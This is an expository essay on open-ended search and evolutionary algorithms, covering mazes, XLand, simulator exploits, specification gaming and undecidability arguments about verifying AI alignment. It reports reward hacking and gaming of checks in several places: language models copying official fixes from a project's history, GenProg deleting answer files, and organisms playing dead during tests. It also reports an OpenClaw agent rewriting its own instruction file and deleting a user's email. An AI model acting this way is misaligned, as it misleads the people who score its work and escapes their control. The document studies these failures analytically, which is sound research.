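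The unplanned structure was therefore in the environments, but the surprise was mild. The researchers were testing their agents on mazes, so they had clearly considered mazes. They could also have known from the encoding that mazes were possible, since a maze is one way to arrange blocks on a grid. They left open whether the adversary would build anything like one. The formula for regret gives some reason to expect that it would, because corridors lengthen a path without blocking it.

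Dennis and colleagues also prove that the protagonist's largest possible regret will be as small as any policy can make it if training reaches an equilibrium. At that point, the protagonist cannot improve by changing its policy alone, and the adversary and antagonist cannot improve even by changing theirs together. The result describes how well the agent will do, but not which environments it will pass through on the way. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training does not always reach an equilibrium.

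### DeepMind's generated worlds

Mazes and obstacle courses give an agent one kind of task. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a three-dimensional environment in which the goals vary as well. A program assembles the landscape from tiles and ramps, and adds cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. It then gives each of up to three players a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. Each player also has either a gadget that freezes an object in place for five seconds or one that removes an object or player for three seconds. There are more than 10¹⁶ possible landscapes of nine by nine tiles, and more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games.

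Training used a filter similar to POET's. The filter accepted a task only if the agent seldom scored highly on it, the agent usually did better than random actions would, and random actions did badly.

The researchers kept two sets of tasks out of training. The first had 11,746 tasks, combining 1,678 generated games and landscapes with seven sets of other players. The second had 42 human-written tasks, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The final agent earned some reward on every generated task that a human could solve, though it had practiced none of them. This is a low standard, since one rewarded moment out of 900 is enough.

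Stooke and colleagues describe several behaviors as emergent, meaning that they had not trained for them directly. Three of these show how much the word can cover:

- In one task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor, and there was no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge of the floor, froze the slab in place and walked up it.
- In another, it had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. It pushed the cubes into one arrangement after another for most of a minute, looking at them in between, and stopped when it had a correct one. The agent cannot see its reward, so it had to recognize success from the image.
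- When the agent could choose between two equally close spheres, one of which another player wanted, it increasingly took the other one as training went on. On average this did not clearly raise its score.

The ramp is the most striking of these, because the program that generated the training landscapes always provided access to upper floors. But the researchers had designed a task that called for a makeshift ramp, so they had imagined the final behavior. They had not planned the route the agent took to it, and they are unsure how to interpret it. The agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or it may disturb its surroundings when nothing else works. The choice of sphere is not a surprise in the usual sense, because Stooke and colleagues had hypothesized that agents might learn to avoid conflict and built the game to check.

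The agent failed some tasks by falling into a chasm it could not escape. The training landscapes had contained no such traps, but this alone would not have predicted the failure, because they had contained no inaccessible upper floors either, and the agent coped with one of those. The designers could work out from the encoding exactly which situations the agent would never meet in training, but not which of those it would handle.

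*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes a version of XLand with more varied worlds, including rules about what happens when objects meet. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they touch and leave a purple cube behind. The program can hide these rules from the agent, AdA, which must then find them by experiment. AdA gets several tries at each task and remembers earlier ones, but its network does not change between tries.

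The team tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks and 58 written by people, none of which it had seen in training. When playing alone, it improved with more tries on over 80% of the generated tasks. On 30 of the human-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. It typically tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently.

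In two-player tasks, a pair of AdA agents learned within a few tries to divide the work between them. The team writes that training had "not explicitly incentivised" this, apart from giving both players the same goal. But a shared goal is a strong incentive when two players can finish sooner than one, and the team lists division of labor among the abilities that its tasks require. The behavior was unplanned in the sense that nobody rewarded it separately, but the designers had built a world where it would help the players reach their goal.

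AdA also failed at a task that people could do, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so a designer who knew what the generator usually produced would have had good reason to expect the failure.

### When the environment is text or software

More recent systems use richer encodings. Aki, Ikeda and colleagues (*LLM-POET*, 2024) used OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 Turbo to write courses for simulated soft robots. They first trained it on courses they had made and described by hand. Given a description such as "difficult environment with mountains", the model returns a grid of characters, each standing for a type of block or an empty space. To create a new course, the program either reuses an old description or has a language model alter it.

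The model produced pyramids and spikes, although the words "pyramid" and "spiky" did not appear in the descriptions and none of the handmade courses had blocks arranged vertically. Both words were almost certainly in GPT-3.5's original training data, which makes this less surprising. But the researchers could no longer tell from their own examples what the generator would build. They could still rely on getting a valid grid, because a further step corrected any output that had the wrong number of characters, or characters that stood for nothing, before a robot encountered it.

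Aki and colleagues measured how much more the robots gained from training with transfer than from ordinary training on the same courses. The extra gain averaged 1.11 points with the language model, about a third more than the 0.83 points with the kind of network used in *Enhanced POET*. Both figures have an uncertainty of 0.42, so the language model's advantage may not be real. The researchers report no unexpected behavior by the robots.

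Software environments pose a different problem, because they can contain things their designers overlooked. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes language models trained and tested in environments built from software projects, where they had to fix errors or add missing functions. Some of the models earned reward by finding solutions that were already there. In a task from SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix errors in real programs, one model searched the project's saved history, found the official fix and applied it. In another environment, a model was supposed to write a function but copied it from a folder left over from an earlier build.

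Programmers routinely look through a project's history and copy files, so the behavior itself was unsurprising. The surprise was that the environment contained the answers. POET's designers could list everything in their world in a table with five rows, but a software project may have thousands of files. After finding the problem, the *Maco-RL* researchers deleted the revealing history and the spare copies. They also restored the original test files before scoring, so that a model could not raise its score by changing the tests.

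## The view that open-ended search is unpredictable by its nature

The *Maco-RL* researchers stopped their models from copying the official fix by deleting the history that contained it. Some researchers doubt that such repairs can ever make open-ended search predictable, because they think the surprises come from the nature of the search. They point to how little a designer controls directly, to theorems about what can be known about a program without running it, and to the definition of open-endedness.

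### A designer who sets only the incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, or to an organization that hands out research grants. Someone who wants a program to recognize cats can reward it for recognizing cats. Someone who hopes that an open-ended search will produce general intelligence has to choose conditions under which intelligence might arise, and then wait. They distinguish three levels at which things can go wrong:

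- **Ideal objective.** This is what the experimenter really wants, which normally includes doing no harm.
- **Explicit incentives.** These are the pressures that the algorithm actually applies, such as a score or a rule about which programs get to reproduce.
- **Agent incentives.** These are the things that the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn for themselves.

Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as their main example, imagining that someone had started it to obtain beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with that goal. Evolution nevertheless produced humans, who have their own incentives, including hunger and sexual desire. These incentives once served reproduction well, but people now use birth control, and Ecoffet and colleagues note that in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill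 more people than starvation does.

In directed search, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the objective. Sims, for example, wanted creatures that walked but mistranslated that goal into a reward for speed. In open-ended search, Ecoffet and colleagues call the explicit incentive a "speculative hypothesis" about which creative forces will lead to something the designer wants. A designer can therefore implement it correctly and still have little idea where it will lead. POET's rule for admitting new courses worked as Wang and colleagues intended, but nobody could have inferred from it that a walker would learn to stand up among stumps and then replace the walker on the flat course. POET's walkers have no agent incentives of their own, since their networks change only when the program trains them. If agents kept learning by themselves, the designer would have to consider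 their incentives too.

Ecoffet and colleagues think a gap between the levels can be good. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life exists because people stopped serving evolution's explicit incentive. A designer might want agents that outgrow their incentives, although much AI safety research aims to prevent this.

They also explain why someone might doubt that a designer can constrain such a search at all. The starting conditions are far removed from the eventual products, and small changes can have large effects through coevolution, chaos and early accidents. Interventions in nature often go wrong for similar reasons. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to control a pest damaged the ecosystem without affecting the pest. But people can sometimes reshape what evolution has produced, as they did when they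 bred tame foxes in only 30 generations.

Working indirectly makes the outcome harder to forecast, but designers can still predict some features of it. PAIRED's designers did not choose the mazes their agents would face, yet they proved that the protagonist's largest regret would be as small as possible if training reached an equilibrium.

### Programs that have to be run

A process is *computationally irreducible* if no shortcut gives its outcome faster than following it step by step. Wolfram (2003), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, explains the idea by contrast with the Earth's orbit, where a formula directly gives the Earth's position in a million years, without tracing a million orbits. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, gives another example of a process with a shortcut. Suppose a single bacterium divides, its daughters divide, and so on for 30 generations. A program that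 adds the new bacteria one by one needs over a billion additions, but a program that doubles the total each time needs only 30 steps. The process would be irreducible if counting one by one were the fastest possible method.

The philosopher Mark Bedau used this idea to define a kind of emergence. As *Strengthening Weak Emergence* explains, Bedau calls a large-scale state weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the system's starting state and rules. If evolving programs are like this, thinking harder would not have prevented Sims and others from being surprised. Lehman and colleagues appeal to the same idea to explain how an algorithm can surprise its author, though they do not formally prove that digital evolution must produce surprises.

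Some questions about programs have also been proved to have no general method of solution. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is the *halting problem*, and many questions about safety have no general method of solution for the same reason. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program will ever delete a file. For any program P that has no access to files, we could write a new program that runs P and then deletes a file. The new program would delete a file exactly when P stops, so the checker would reveal whether P stops. Since no program can do this in every case, the checker cannot exist.

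Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the proof as part of its argument that nobody can verify whether a general AI is aligned, or roughly, whether it pursues what people intend.

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, apply similar methods to open-ended evolution. The systems they study have no random element, and the observer fully knows the rules and the starting state. A system shows *strong* open-ended evolution if its states keep reaching new levels of complexity without falling back much. A program that prints every possible string in order produces new strings forever, so they measure complexity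 in ways that give low values to both random and regular strings.

In one formal proof, a state counts as adapted if it contains nearly all the information needed to describe the environment. The proof shows that if some program could compute when adapted states will occur, the complexity of those states could not keep growing steadily. Strong open-ended evolution requires that steady growth, so any system that has it must also have adapted states that no program can predict in general. This is probably the best support for the view that open-ended search is unpredictable by nature, because the unpredictability is a condition of the growth and not a result of the observer lacking information.

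The proof assumes that the system has infinitely many possible states, which no real computer has. In principle, a large enough computer could simulate a finite system without random elements until the system repeated itself. But Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that checking one computer this way takes a much bigger one, which would itself need an even bigger one to check it. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) similarly argues that, because so many organisms are possible, evolution on Earth is open-ended in practice and continuing novelty is "expected rather than exceptional".

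A more important limitation is that these theorems rule out only a single method that works for every program. Tabatabaei Ghomi notes that there could still be many methods that each work for a broad class of programs. The designer of an AI system also chooses the program. Melo and colleagues describe a neural network that always finishes in a fixed number of steps, followed by a second program, the judge, which checks the output. If the output fails the check, the system returns a default answer that is known to pass. Everything the system returns therefore passes the check, even if nobody can predict the network's output.

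This guarantee can fail when an agent calls the network repeatedly. The agent may never stop, and a judge that checks each output separately does not check the sequence as a whole. Melo and colleagues therefore propose that such systems always be required to stop after a limited number of steps. They acknowledge that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty. For some purposes a much cruder safeguard is enough, such as the read-only permission that would have protected the OpenClaw user's email.

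Having to run a program to learn what it does is also a much smaller problem in a simulation, where Sims could run the creatures and watch. It matters more when the first full run takes place in the real world, or when the program's behavior depends on messages from people its designers have never met.

### Unpredictability from the definition

Sheth and colleagues base their argument on Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, which requires both novelty and learnability. Novelty means that for an observer who stops learning, there are always later products that are harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing a longer history always reduces the observer's prediction error. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who knows only Newton's mechanics. The student would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and modern particle physics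 harder still, but learning each theory helps with understanding the next.

Sheth and colleagues add the assumption that a lower error means the observer gave the product a higher probability. If *P*ₜ(*T*) is the probability that the observer at time *t* gave to the product that actually appears at time *T*, novelty then seems to imply that

for all *t* and all *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* with E[*P*ₜ(*T*)] > E[*P*ₜ(*T*′)]

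However far ahead an observer tries to predict, something that comes later will be less predictable. Sheth and colleagues conclude that unpredictability is "structurally part of" open-endedness. They contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward at least gives an observer reason to expect high-reward behavior.

The last step is not quite valid, because averaging can reverse the order. Suppose the observer gives the earlier product a probability of 40%, and gives the later one 90% half the time and 10% the other half. With the usual logarithmic measure of error, the earlier product has an average error of 0.92 and the later one 1.20. The later product is therefore harder to predict by this measure, even though its average probability, 50%, is higher.

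The argument is easy to repair by stating its conclusion in terms of error, but the conclusion is then the same as the novelty condition, because Hughes and colleagues define an open-ended system partly as one that becomes harder to predict. It is still an open question whether a given system meets this condition, and for how long. Hughes and colleagues think that AdA, the DeepMind agent that learned in generated worlds, met it for about a month of training before its novelty began to level off.

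A simple example shows what does and does not follow from the definition. A counter starts at 0, and at each step a coin toss decides whether it goes up or down by 1. Mathematicians call this a *random walk*. If we measure error by squaring the difference between forecast and outcome, the best forecast is always the counter's present value, and the average error ℓ in predicting step *T* from step *t* equals the number of steps ahead:

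E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] = *T* − *t*

A prediction made at the start has an error of 1 for step 1 and 100 for step 100. An observer who waits until step 99 can predict step 100 with an error of only 1. The walk is therefore both novel and learnable. As Sheth and colleagues expect, an observer who knows the rule also gives the actual value a lower probability further ahead, on average 50% at one step and 5.6% at a hundred.

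Most people would hesitate to call a coin-tossing counter open-ended. Hughes and colleagues wanted to exclude systems whose only novelty comes from chance, such as a television showing static, but their conditions still admit systems in which chance accumulates. The forecasting error doesn't need to grow much. The temperature in a room with a thermostat wanders a little and returns toward its average, so the error might be 1/2 one hour ahead, 3/4 two hours ahead and 7/8 three hours ahead. The error would keep rising as the forecast reached further ahead, without ever reaching 1, and the room would count as open-ended.

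Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, criticize the definition on related grounds. They argue that a system can be novel and learnable without gaining any information that helps it do better. Their own definition uses the amount of information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given average reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward in a way that requires this amount to grow in proportion to time.

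Under this definition, choosing among a fixed number of slot machines is not open-ended, because specifying the best machine takes only a limited amount of information. Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment has infinitely many switches, each of which raises or lowers the reward by an unknown amount. About one switch in six is worth turning on, so there is always another good one to find. This seems closer to what researchers want from open-ended search than a random walk does. But the new definition, like the old one, contains nothing about harm.

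### From unpredictability to danger

A robot could meet both conditions and never do harm. Suppose it wanders back and forth along an endless corridor, as the coin-tossing counter does, and can hurt someone only by leaving the corridor. Its position becomes harder to predict the further ahead one looks, and a longer history improves the forecast. But it never leaves the corridor, because the walls keep its side-to-side drift within a meter of the center line.

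This robot meets the conditions of novelty and learnability but is not dangerous, so those conditions alone do not imply danger. The argument also needs the premise that the features becoming harder to predict are ones that affect harm.

Hughes and colleagues' definition can be used to state this premise because it lets the observer choose what to predict. In their example, an oracle that knows perfect strategy in Go watches AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learn the game. If the oracle predicts only how well AlphaZero will do against it, it never finds AlphaZero's play novel. (Other researchers have based a view of AI on such cases, where one can predict the result but not the moves.) Similarly, someone who predicts only how much harm the robot will do is always right. To show that an open-ended system is dangerous, one would have to show that the amount of harm it does is novel, or that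 the harm is large for some other reason.

This premise is plausible for some systems. Suppose the walls are removed and the robot causes an accident if it is 30 or more steps from its starting point. The chance that it is that far away, as calculated at the start, is about 0.35% at step 100 and about 77% at step 10,000. If people accept a risk of up to 1%, the robot is within that limit at step 100 but not at step 10,000. Sheth and colleagues describe this pattern as a failure of safety certification over time. Their own example is a system that makes scientific discoveries, a few of which might help someone create a dangerous biological agent. The harm from such a system depends on what it discovers, which nobody can foresee.

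The premise could also be true because a system can change its own limits, and a limit on harm gives little protection if the system can rewrite it. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that an OpenClaw agent set up a nightly task that added new instructions to the file governing its behavior, and that people noticed the change two weeks later.

Novelty and learnability also do not guarantee that a search which goes on long enough will try everything, including something terrible. Hughes and colleagues mention programs modeled on AlphaZero that played Go at a superhuman level but lost to strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. The programs' training had evidently missed part of the game. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list other conditions that could connect a capable AI with catastrophe, including autonomy, access to outside systems, the ability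 to keep operating, and weak safeguards. They argue that each step from an initial failure to a catastrophe needs its own evidence.

Sheth and colleagues concede a similar gap in their discussion of alignment. They write that novelty and learnability alone are not enough to derive a loss of alignment, which also requires a measure of how well a product agrees with human values. Harm cannot be derived from those two either, and they introduce it as a separate quantity. They conclude only that unpredictability limits people's ability to anticipate harm, not that disaster will follow. Even the limited claim does not hold for the robot in the corridor, because anyone can anticipate its harm perfectly.

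They could fairly reply that the example assumes knowledge that people usually lack. We know that the walls will hold and that nothing else about the robot matters because we invented the example. Sheth and colleagues stress that it is hard to list the possible failures of a system whose products go beyond its original design. This seems right for an AI that writes and runs its own software with access to the internet, but it is less convincing for POET, whose walkers could not affect anything outside the simulation. The strength of the argument therefore depends on what a system can affect, which its open-endedness does not determine.

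Sheth and colleagues also argue that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", so that improving any two must make the third worse. This cannot be right as a general law, because the robot in the corridor could move faster and so cover more ground without becoming less safe. It is more persuasive as a description of how people release software. Sheth and colleagues report that a public collection of add-ons for OpenClaw grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days, and that a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it.

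Learnability also gives some reason for optimism. In the version without walls, an observer who checks the robot's position at every step and can stop it 29 steps from the start will always prevent the accident, even with little idea of where it would have gone next. Sheth and colleagues similarly recommend evaluating open-ended systems continually as they run instead of testing them once. But this works only if someone can understand the warning signs and intervene in time. The OpenClaw user whose email was disappearing could see what was happening but could not stop the agent remotely.

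### Regularities that might be predictable

Ecoffet and colleagues share this worry, but they also suggest that open-ended search may contain higher-level regularities that form "predictable and exploitable attractors", meaning outcomes that many different histories lead to. A designer who knew of such a regularity could rely on it without predicting the details.

There is a precedent in much simpler systems called elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells holding 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule computes every cell's next value from its own value and its two neighbors' values. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped neighboring cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail, and looked for a new rule that described how the blocks changed. They found one for 240 of the 256 possible elementary rules.

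Their successes included rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can, and which they therefore regard as irreducible. But under rule 110, the pattern 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If that pattern were the only dangerous one, an observer could rule out all future harm after the first step without running the system any further. Israeli and Goldenfeld also combine rule 110 with a much simpler rule, so that each cell holds one value for each rule. The value that follows the simple rule is easy to predict and the other is not, as with the robot's two directions of movement.

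This supports Tabatabaei Ghomi's claim that irreducibility prevents only the most precise predictions, which scientists and engineers rarely need. *Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an inherent limit on the predictability of evolution* (2011) likewise observes that many processes have few possible outcomes, and that when there are a great many, people may not care about most of the differences between them. But it also suggests that evolution may be unusual in having both an unlimited range of outcomes that matter and dynamics too complicated to predict fully.

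Nobody has shown which regularities hold in open-ended search, which weakens the reply. Israeli and Goldenfeld had no general method for finding theirs, so they had to try one block size and one way of discarding detail after another. They could not tell whether they failed on the last 16 rules for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason. The regularity they found in rule 110 is also rather trivial. An evolving population of agents is far more complicated than a row of cells, and there is no reason to assume its regularities would concern the things people care about.

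Ecoffet and colleagues propose several ways to look for regularities in open-ended search. Researchers could restart a search from a saved point with different random seeds and see how far the runs diverge. They could vary the incentives and the environment to find settings that reliably steer the outcome, or train a second program to choose incentives for a precisely specified goal. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues thought the evidence was too weak to settle whether such a search could be both creative and controllable. Sheth and colleagues still present constraints on open-ended search as directions for research. Designers can already impose some regularities, for example by withholding a permission or limiting the number of steps, but they do not yet know what to expect from the search itself.

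## The view that most surprises are bugs and badly written goals

A more practical view is that people cause most of the surprises by making mistakes when they set up the search. An evolutionary algorithm keeps whatever scores well, so if it produces something absurd, either the score or the simulator must have allowed it. A surprise is then much like a failed software test, because it reveals a mistake that the designers can correct before they run the search again.

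Marc Schoenauer and others took this view of their geophysics project in a 1999 paper called "Evolutionary algorithms as fitness function debuggers". The project is one of the cases that Lehman and colleagues collected. The team evolved models of underground rock to match the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored them by a standard geological criterion. The models scored very well, but an expert saw at once that they were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks.

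GenProg, an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty computer programs, provides perhaps the best record of researchers successfully correcting such problems. Its fitness function is the number of tests a repaired program passes. When researchers tested whether a faulty sorting program's output was in order, GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counted as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and it and all its competitors then got perfect scores. In a third, researchers limited the processor time that programs could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues report that in every case the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behavior.

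This view holds that bugs and badly written goals cause most surprises, and that fixing those faults makes a search predictable. GenProg's record is some evidence for both claims, but other cases fit them less well.

### How many surprises come from faults?

Lehman and colleagues sort their 32 anecdotes into four categories but do not say how many belong to each. They present the anecdotes under 27 headings, some of which cover more than one experiment. Counting the experiments separately gives eight in each category.

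| Category | What happened | Headings | Anecdotes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | The score rewarded something the experimenter did not want | 5 | 8 | Sims's falling creatures |
| Unintended debugging | The search exposed a fault in software or hardware | 6 | 8 | Game characters that walked up walls |
| Exceeded expectations | The search found a legitimate solution that the experimenter had not expected | 8 | 8 | A six-legged robot that walked on its elbows |
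| Convergence with biology | The result resembled something in nature | 8 | 8 | Tierra's parasites |

The count depends slightly on how one divides the stories. This count includes Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit in the anecdote that Lehman and colleagues compare it with.

By this count, faults explain about half of the surprises, and software and hardware bugs explain at most a quarter. The true share for bugs is probably lower, because in two of the eight debugging stories the program did not benefit from a bug. In one, researchers deliberately disabled a robot arm's gripper, and the arm learned to hit a box in a way that forced the gripper open. In the other, a bug had switched off a simulated arm's main motor, but the arm still reached its target by slowly turning its elbow away and whipping it back, which turned the whole robot.

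Simulator bugs are therefore not the main source of surprise in this collection. Lehman and colleagues think that the gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". That is a judgment about the whole field, and it cannot be confirmed from their collection, which was selected from 90 submissions.

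A defender of the view could also claim some of the biological cases. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, evolved a swimming creature with a tiny, useless fin on its back, much like a vestigial organ, because his program could shrink body parts but never delete them. In Avida, a system of self-copying programs, some programs doubled in length, as genomes sometimes do in nature. This happened because a mutation made the copying loop copy two instructions between checks for whether it had just copied the last one. In a program of 51 instructions, the 51st is the first of a pair, so the check misses it and copying starts again from the beginning. On the second pass, the 51st instruction is the second of a pair, so copying stops after 102 instructions. Counting both cases as faults raises the total to 18 of 32, which leaves 14 surprises to explain.

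A larger collection covers only failures. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define that term as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Victoria Krakovna, who works at Google DeepMind, keeps a public list called *Specification Gaming Examples*. It began with 30 entries in 2018, and a copy whose most recent entry dates from 2021 has 62. A rough sort by cause gives these numbers:

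| Cause | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A score, rule or judge that a program could satisfy without doing the task | 33 | A robot vacuum cleaner, penalized for hitting its bumper sensors, drove backward because it had no bumpers behind |
| A fault or gap in a simulator, game or learned model | 24 | A creature scored on its average height used a physics bug to leave the simulated room |
| A pattern in the data, or an unplanned physical effect | 5 | An image classifier inferred the labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive |

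Some entries could go in more than one row. The hide-and-seek entry, for instance, includes both box surfing and the hiders who ran away. Dharna and colleagues also separate flawed rewards from flawed environments, but they call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environments together define the task.

The tally is consistent with Lehman and colleagues' view that badly written goals are more common than bugs, but it is not independent evidence, since 14 of the 62 entries cite their collection. It also cannot show that most surprises come from faults, because the list excludes surprising but legitimate solutions.

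### Four exploits and their repairs

The view is most convincing when someone can trace a surprise to a particular line of code or shortcut, as in four of the debugging stories.

**Twitching swimmers.** When Sims tried to evolve swimming creatures, some of them moved through the water at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. His simulator advanced time in small steps. It used Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and accelerations stay constant during each step. A weight on a spring is a simpler system in which the same kind of error arises. If *x* is the weight's position, *v* its velocity, *h* the length of a step and ω a measure of how fast it swings, the values after one step are

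*x*′ = *x* + *hv*

*v*′ = *v* − *h*ω²*x*

The energy *E* is proportional to *v*² + ω²*x*². Putting in the new values gives

*E*′ = (1 + ω²*h*²) *E*

A frictionless spring would keep the same energy, but the simulated one gains some at every step. If ω*h* is 0.01, the gain after 100 steps is about 1%, which hardly anyone would notice. If the weight swings ten times as fast, the gain over the same 100 steps is about 170%. So a simulator can work well for ordinary motion, as Sims's did, and still add energy to a creature that twitches.

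Sims's jumping creatures exploited a separate bug in the collision code. They knocked the corners of two body parts together in a way that triggered an error and threw them into the air.

**Vibrating robots.** Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator chose the length of its time step from the number of cells, with longer steps for robots that had fewer. The exploit had four parts:

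1. The robots evolved bodies with only a few cells, so the simulator used a long time step.
2. During one step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision.
3. The simulator pushed the cells back up to correct their position.
4. Each push added energy, and repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

A cell moving down at speed *v* can sink by as much as *vh* during a time step of length *h*. If the corrective push is proportional to depth, as a spring's is, the energy it adds is proportional to the square of the depth. A step three times as long could then add nine times as much energy.

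In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes that stop a plane when it lands on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks onto a cable, and the program adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected a long search but got nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved programs applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the recorded number rolled over to zero, much as a four-digit counter goes from 9999 to 0000. Because the score penalized stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot, a recorded force of zero earned a perfect score.

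In the video game NERO, players train a team of robots that evolve during play. Players can put up walls so that the robots learn to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls and over them. The cause was a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine NERO was built on.

| Exploit | Repair | What happened next |
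|---|---|---|
| Twitching swimmers | Sims patched the simulator | Creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics |
| Vibrating robots | The researchers added damping at the ground, set a larger minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step | The system produced gaits like those of an inchworm and a galloping horse |
| Aircraft brake | Lehman and colleagues describe none | Feldt developed ideas for using evolution to test software |
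| Walking up walls | The NERO team closed the loophole | The robots walked around the walls |

These cases support the view well. The three repairs that Lehman and colleagues describe all led to the kind of behavior the researchers had wanted. Feldt's experience was also useful, since an algorithm that finds faults nobody knew about is a good way to test software.

However, people had to notice each exploit before they could fix it, and these were easy to notice because the robots were walking up walls and Feldt's programs were suspiciously good. An overflow that made a mediocre brake look slightly better might have stayed in the simulator.

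### When the repair is not enough

Peter Krcah also tried to evolve creatures that could jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes it produced tall towers that did not move. If weight is evenly spread, a 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm raises its center of gravity from 7.5 cm to 14.5 cm. A motionless 30 cm tower scores higher because its center of gravity is already at 15 cm.

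Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower would score almost nothing under this rule. But some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as high as before. The scores surprised Krcah, who found the explanation only by watching the creatures. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and turned over, which lifted the foot high into the air without a jump.

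The change corrected a real fault, and the new score measures jumping better than the old one for most bodies, but it fails for a tall body that turns upside down. Both scores measure an absolute height, which gives tall creatures an advantage. Someone who had recognized this after the first exploit might have predicted the second, or at least looked for it.

William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a model of the forces between atoms, which they had checked thoroughly. The evolutionary algorithm put all the atoms at the same point, which gave them very low energy in the model. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but they ended the collaboration after the next search found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law.

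The model had presumably worked well for the arrangements physicists usually study. But an evolutionary algorithm isn't limited to those, and if the model is wrong about others, the algorithm will select the ones whose energy the model underestimates. The physicists' checks were therefore weaker evidence than they appeared.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar sequence in reinforcement learning. A research team trained agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemies could regenerate their shields, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing the fight. After the team dealt with this, the agents learned to leave the area where the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought rather well. The researchers saw the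 reward rising and thought training was going as planned until they looked at what the agents were doing. They then changed how the program handled the boundary.

Exploits also continued after repairs in two other cases. Digital organisms evolved to play dead during a test, and the first repair only partly worked. In hide-and-seek, box surfing appeared after OpenAI had stopped the hiders from running away. These cases show that one repair is weak evidence that the next run will be free of exploits. They don't show that repairs usually fail, since people are more likely to tell a story with a second surprise in it.

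There is a general reason to expect more than one fault. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites a formal definition by Skalse and others, under which a reward is hackable if optimizing it can reduce the true reward. Let *J*(π) be how well a policy π does what the designer wants, and let *R*(π) be the reward it earns. The reward is hackable if there are two policies for which

*R*(π₂) > *R*(π₁) but *J*(π₂) < *J*(π₁)

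In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, players get points for hitting targets along the course. An agent at OpenAI learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. A designer can remove the pair of policies that caused the problem, but other such pairs will remain. According to the textbook, most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree, so a corrected reward will usually be hackable too.

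### When there is little to repair

The view also has difficulty with evolved hardware, where the search tests circuits on a physical chip instead of in a simulator. Adrian Thompson used a chip that software can rewire to evolve a circuit that could distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, a circuit did this perfectly. Thompson had hoped for that result, but the way the circuit worked was a surprise. It depended on the temperature in the laboratory and on manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because those parts had affected the rest through some subtle electromagnetic coupling.

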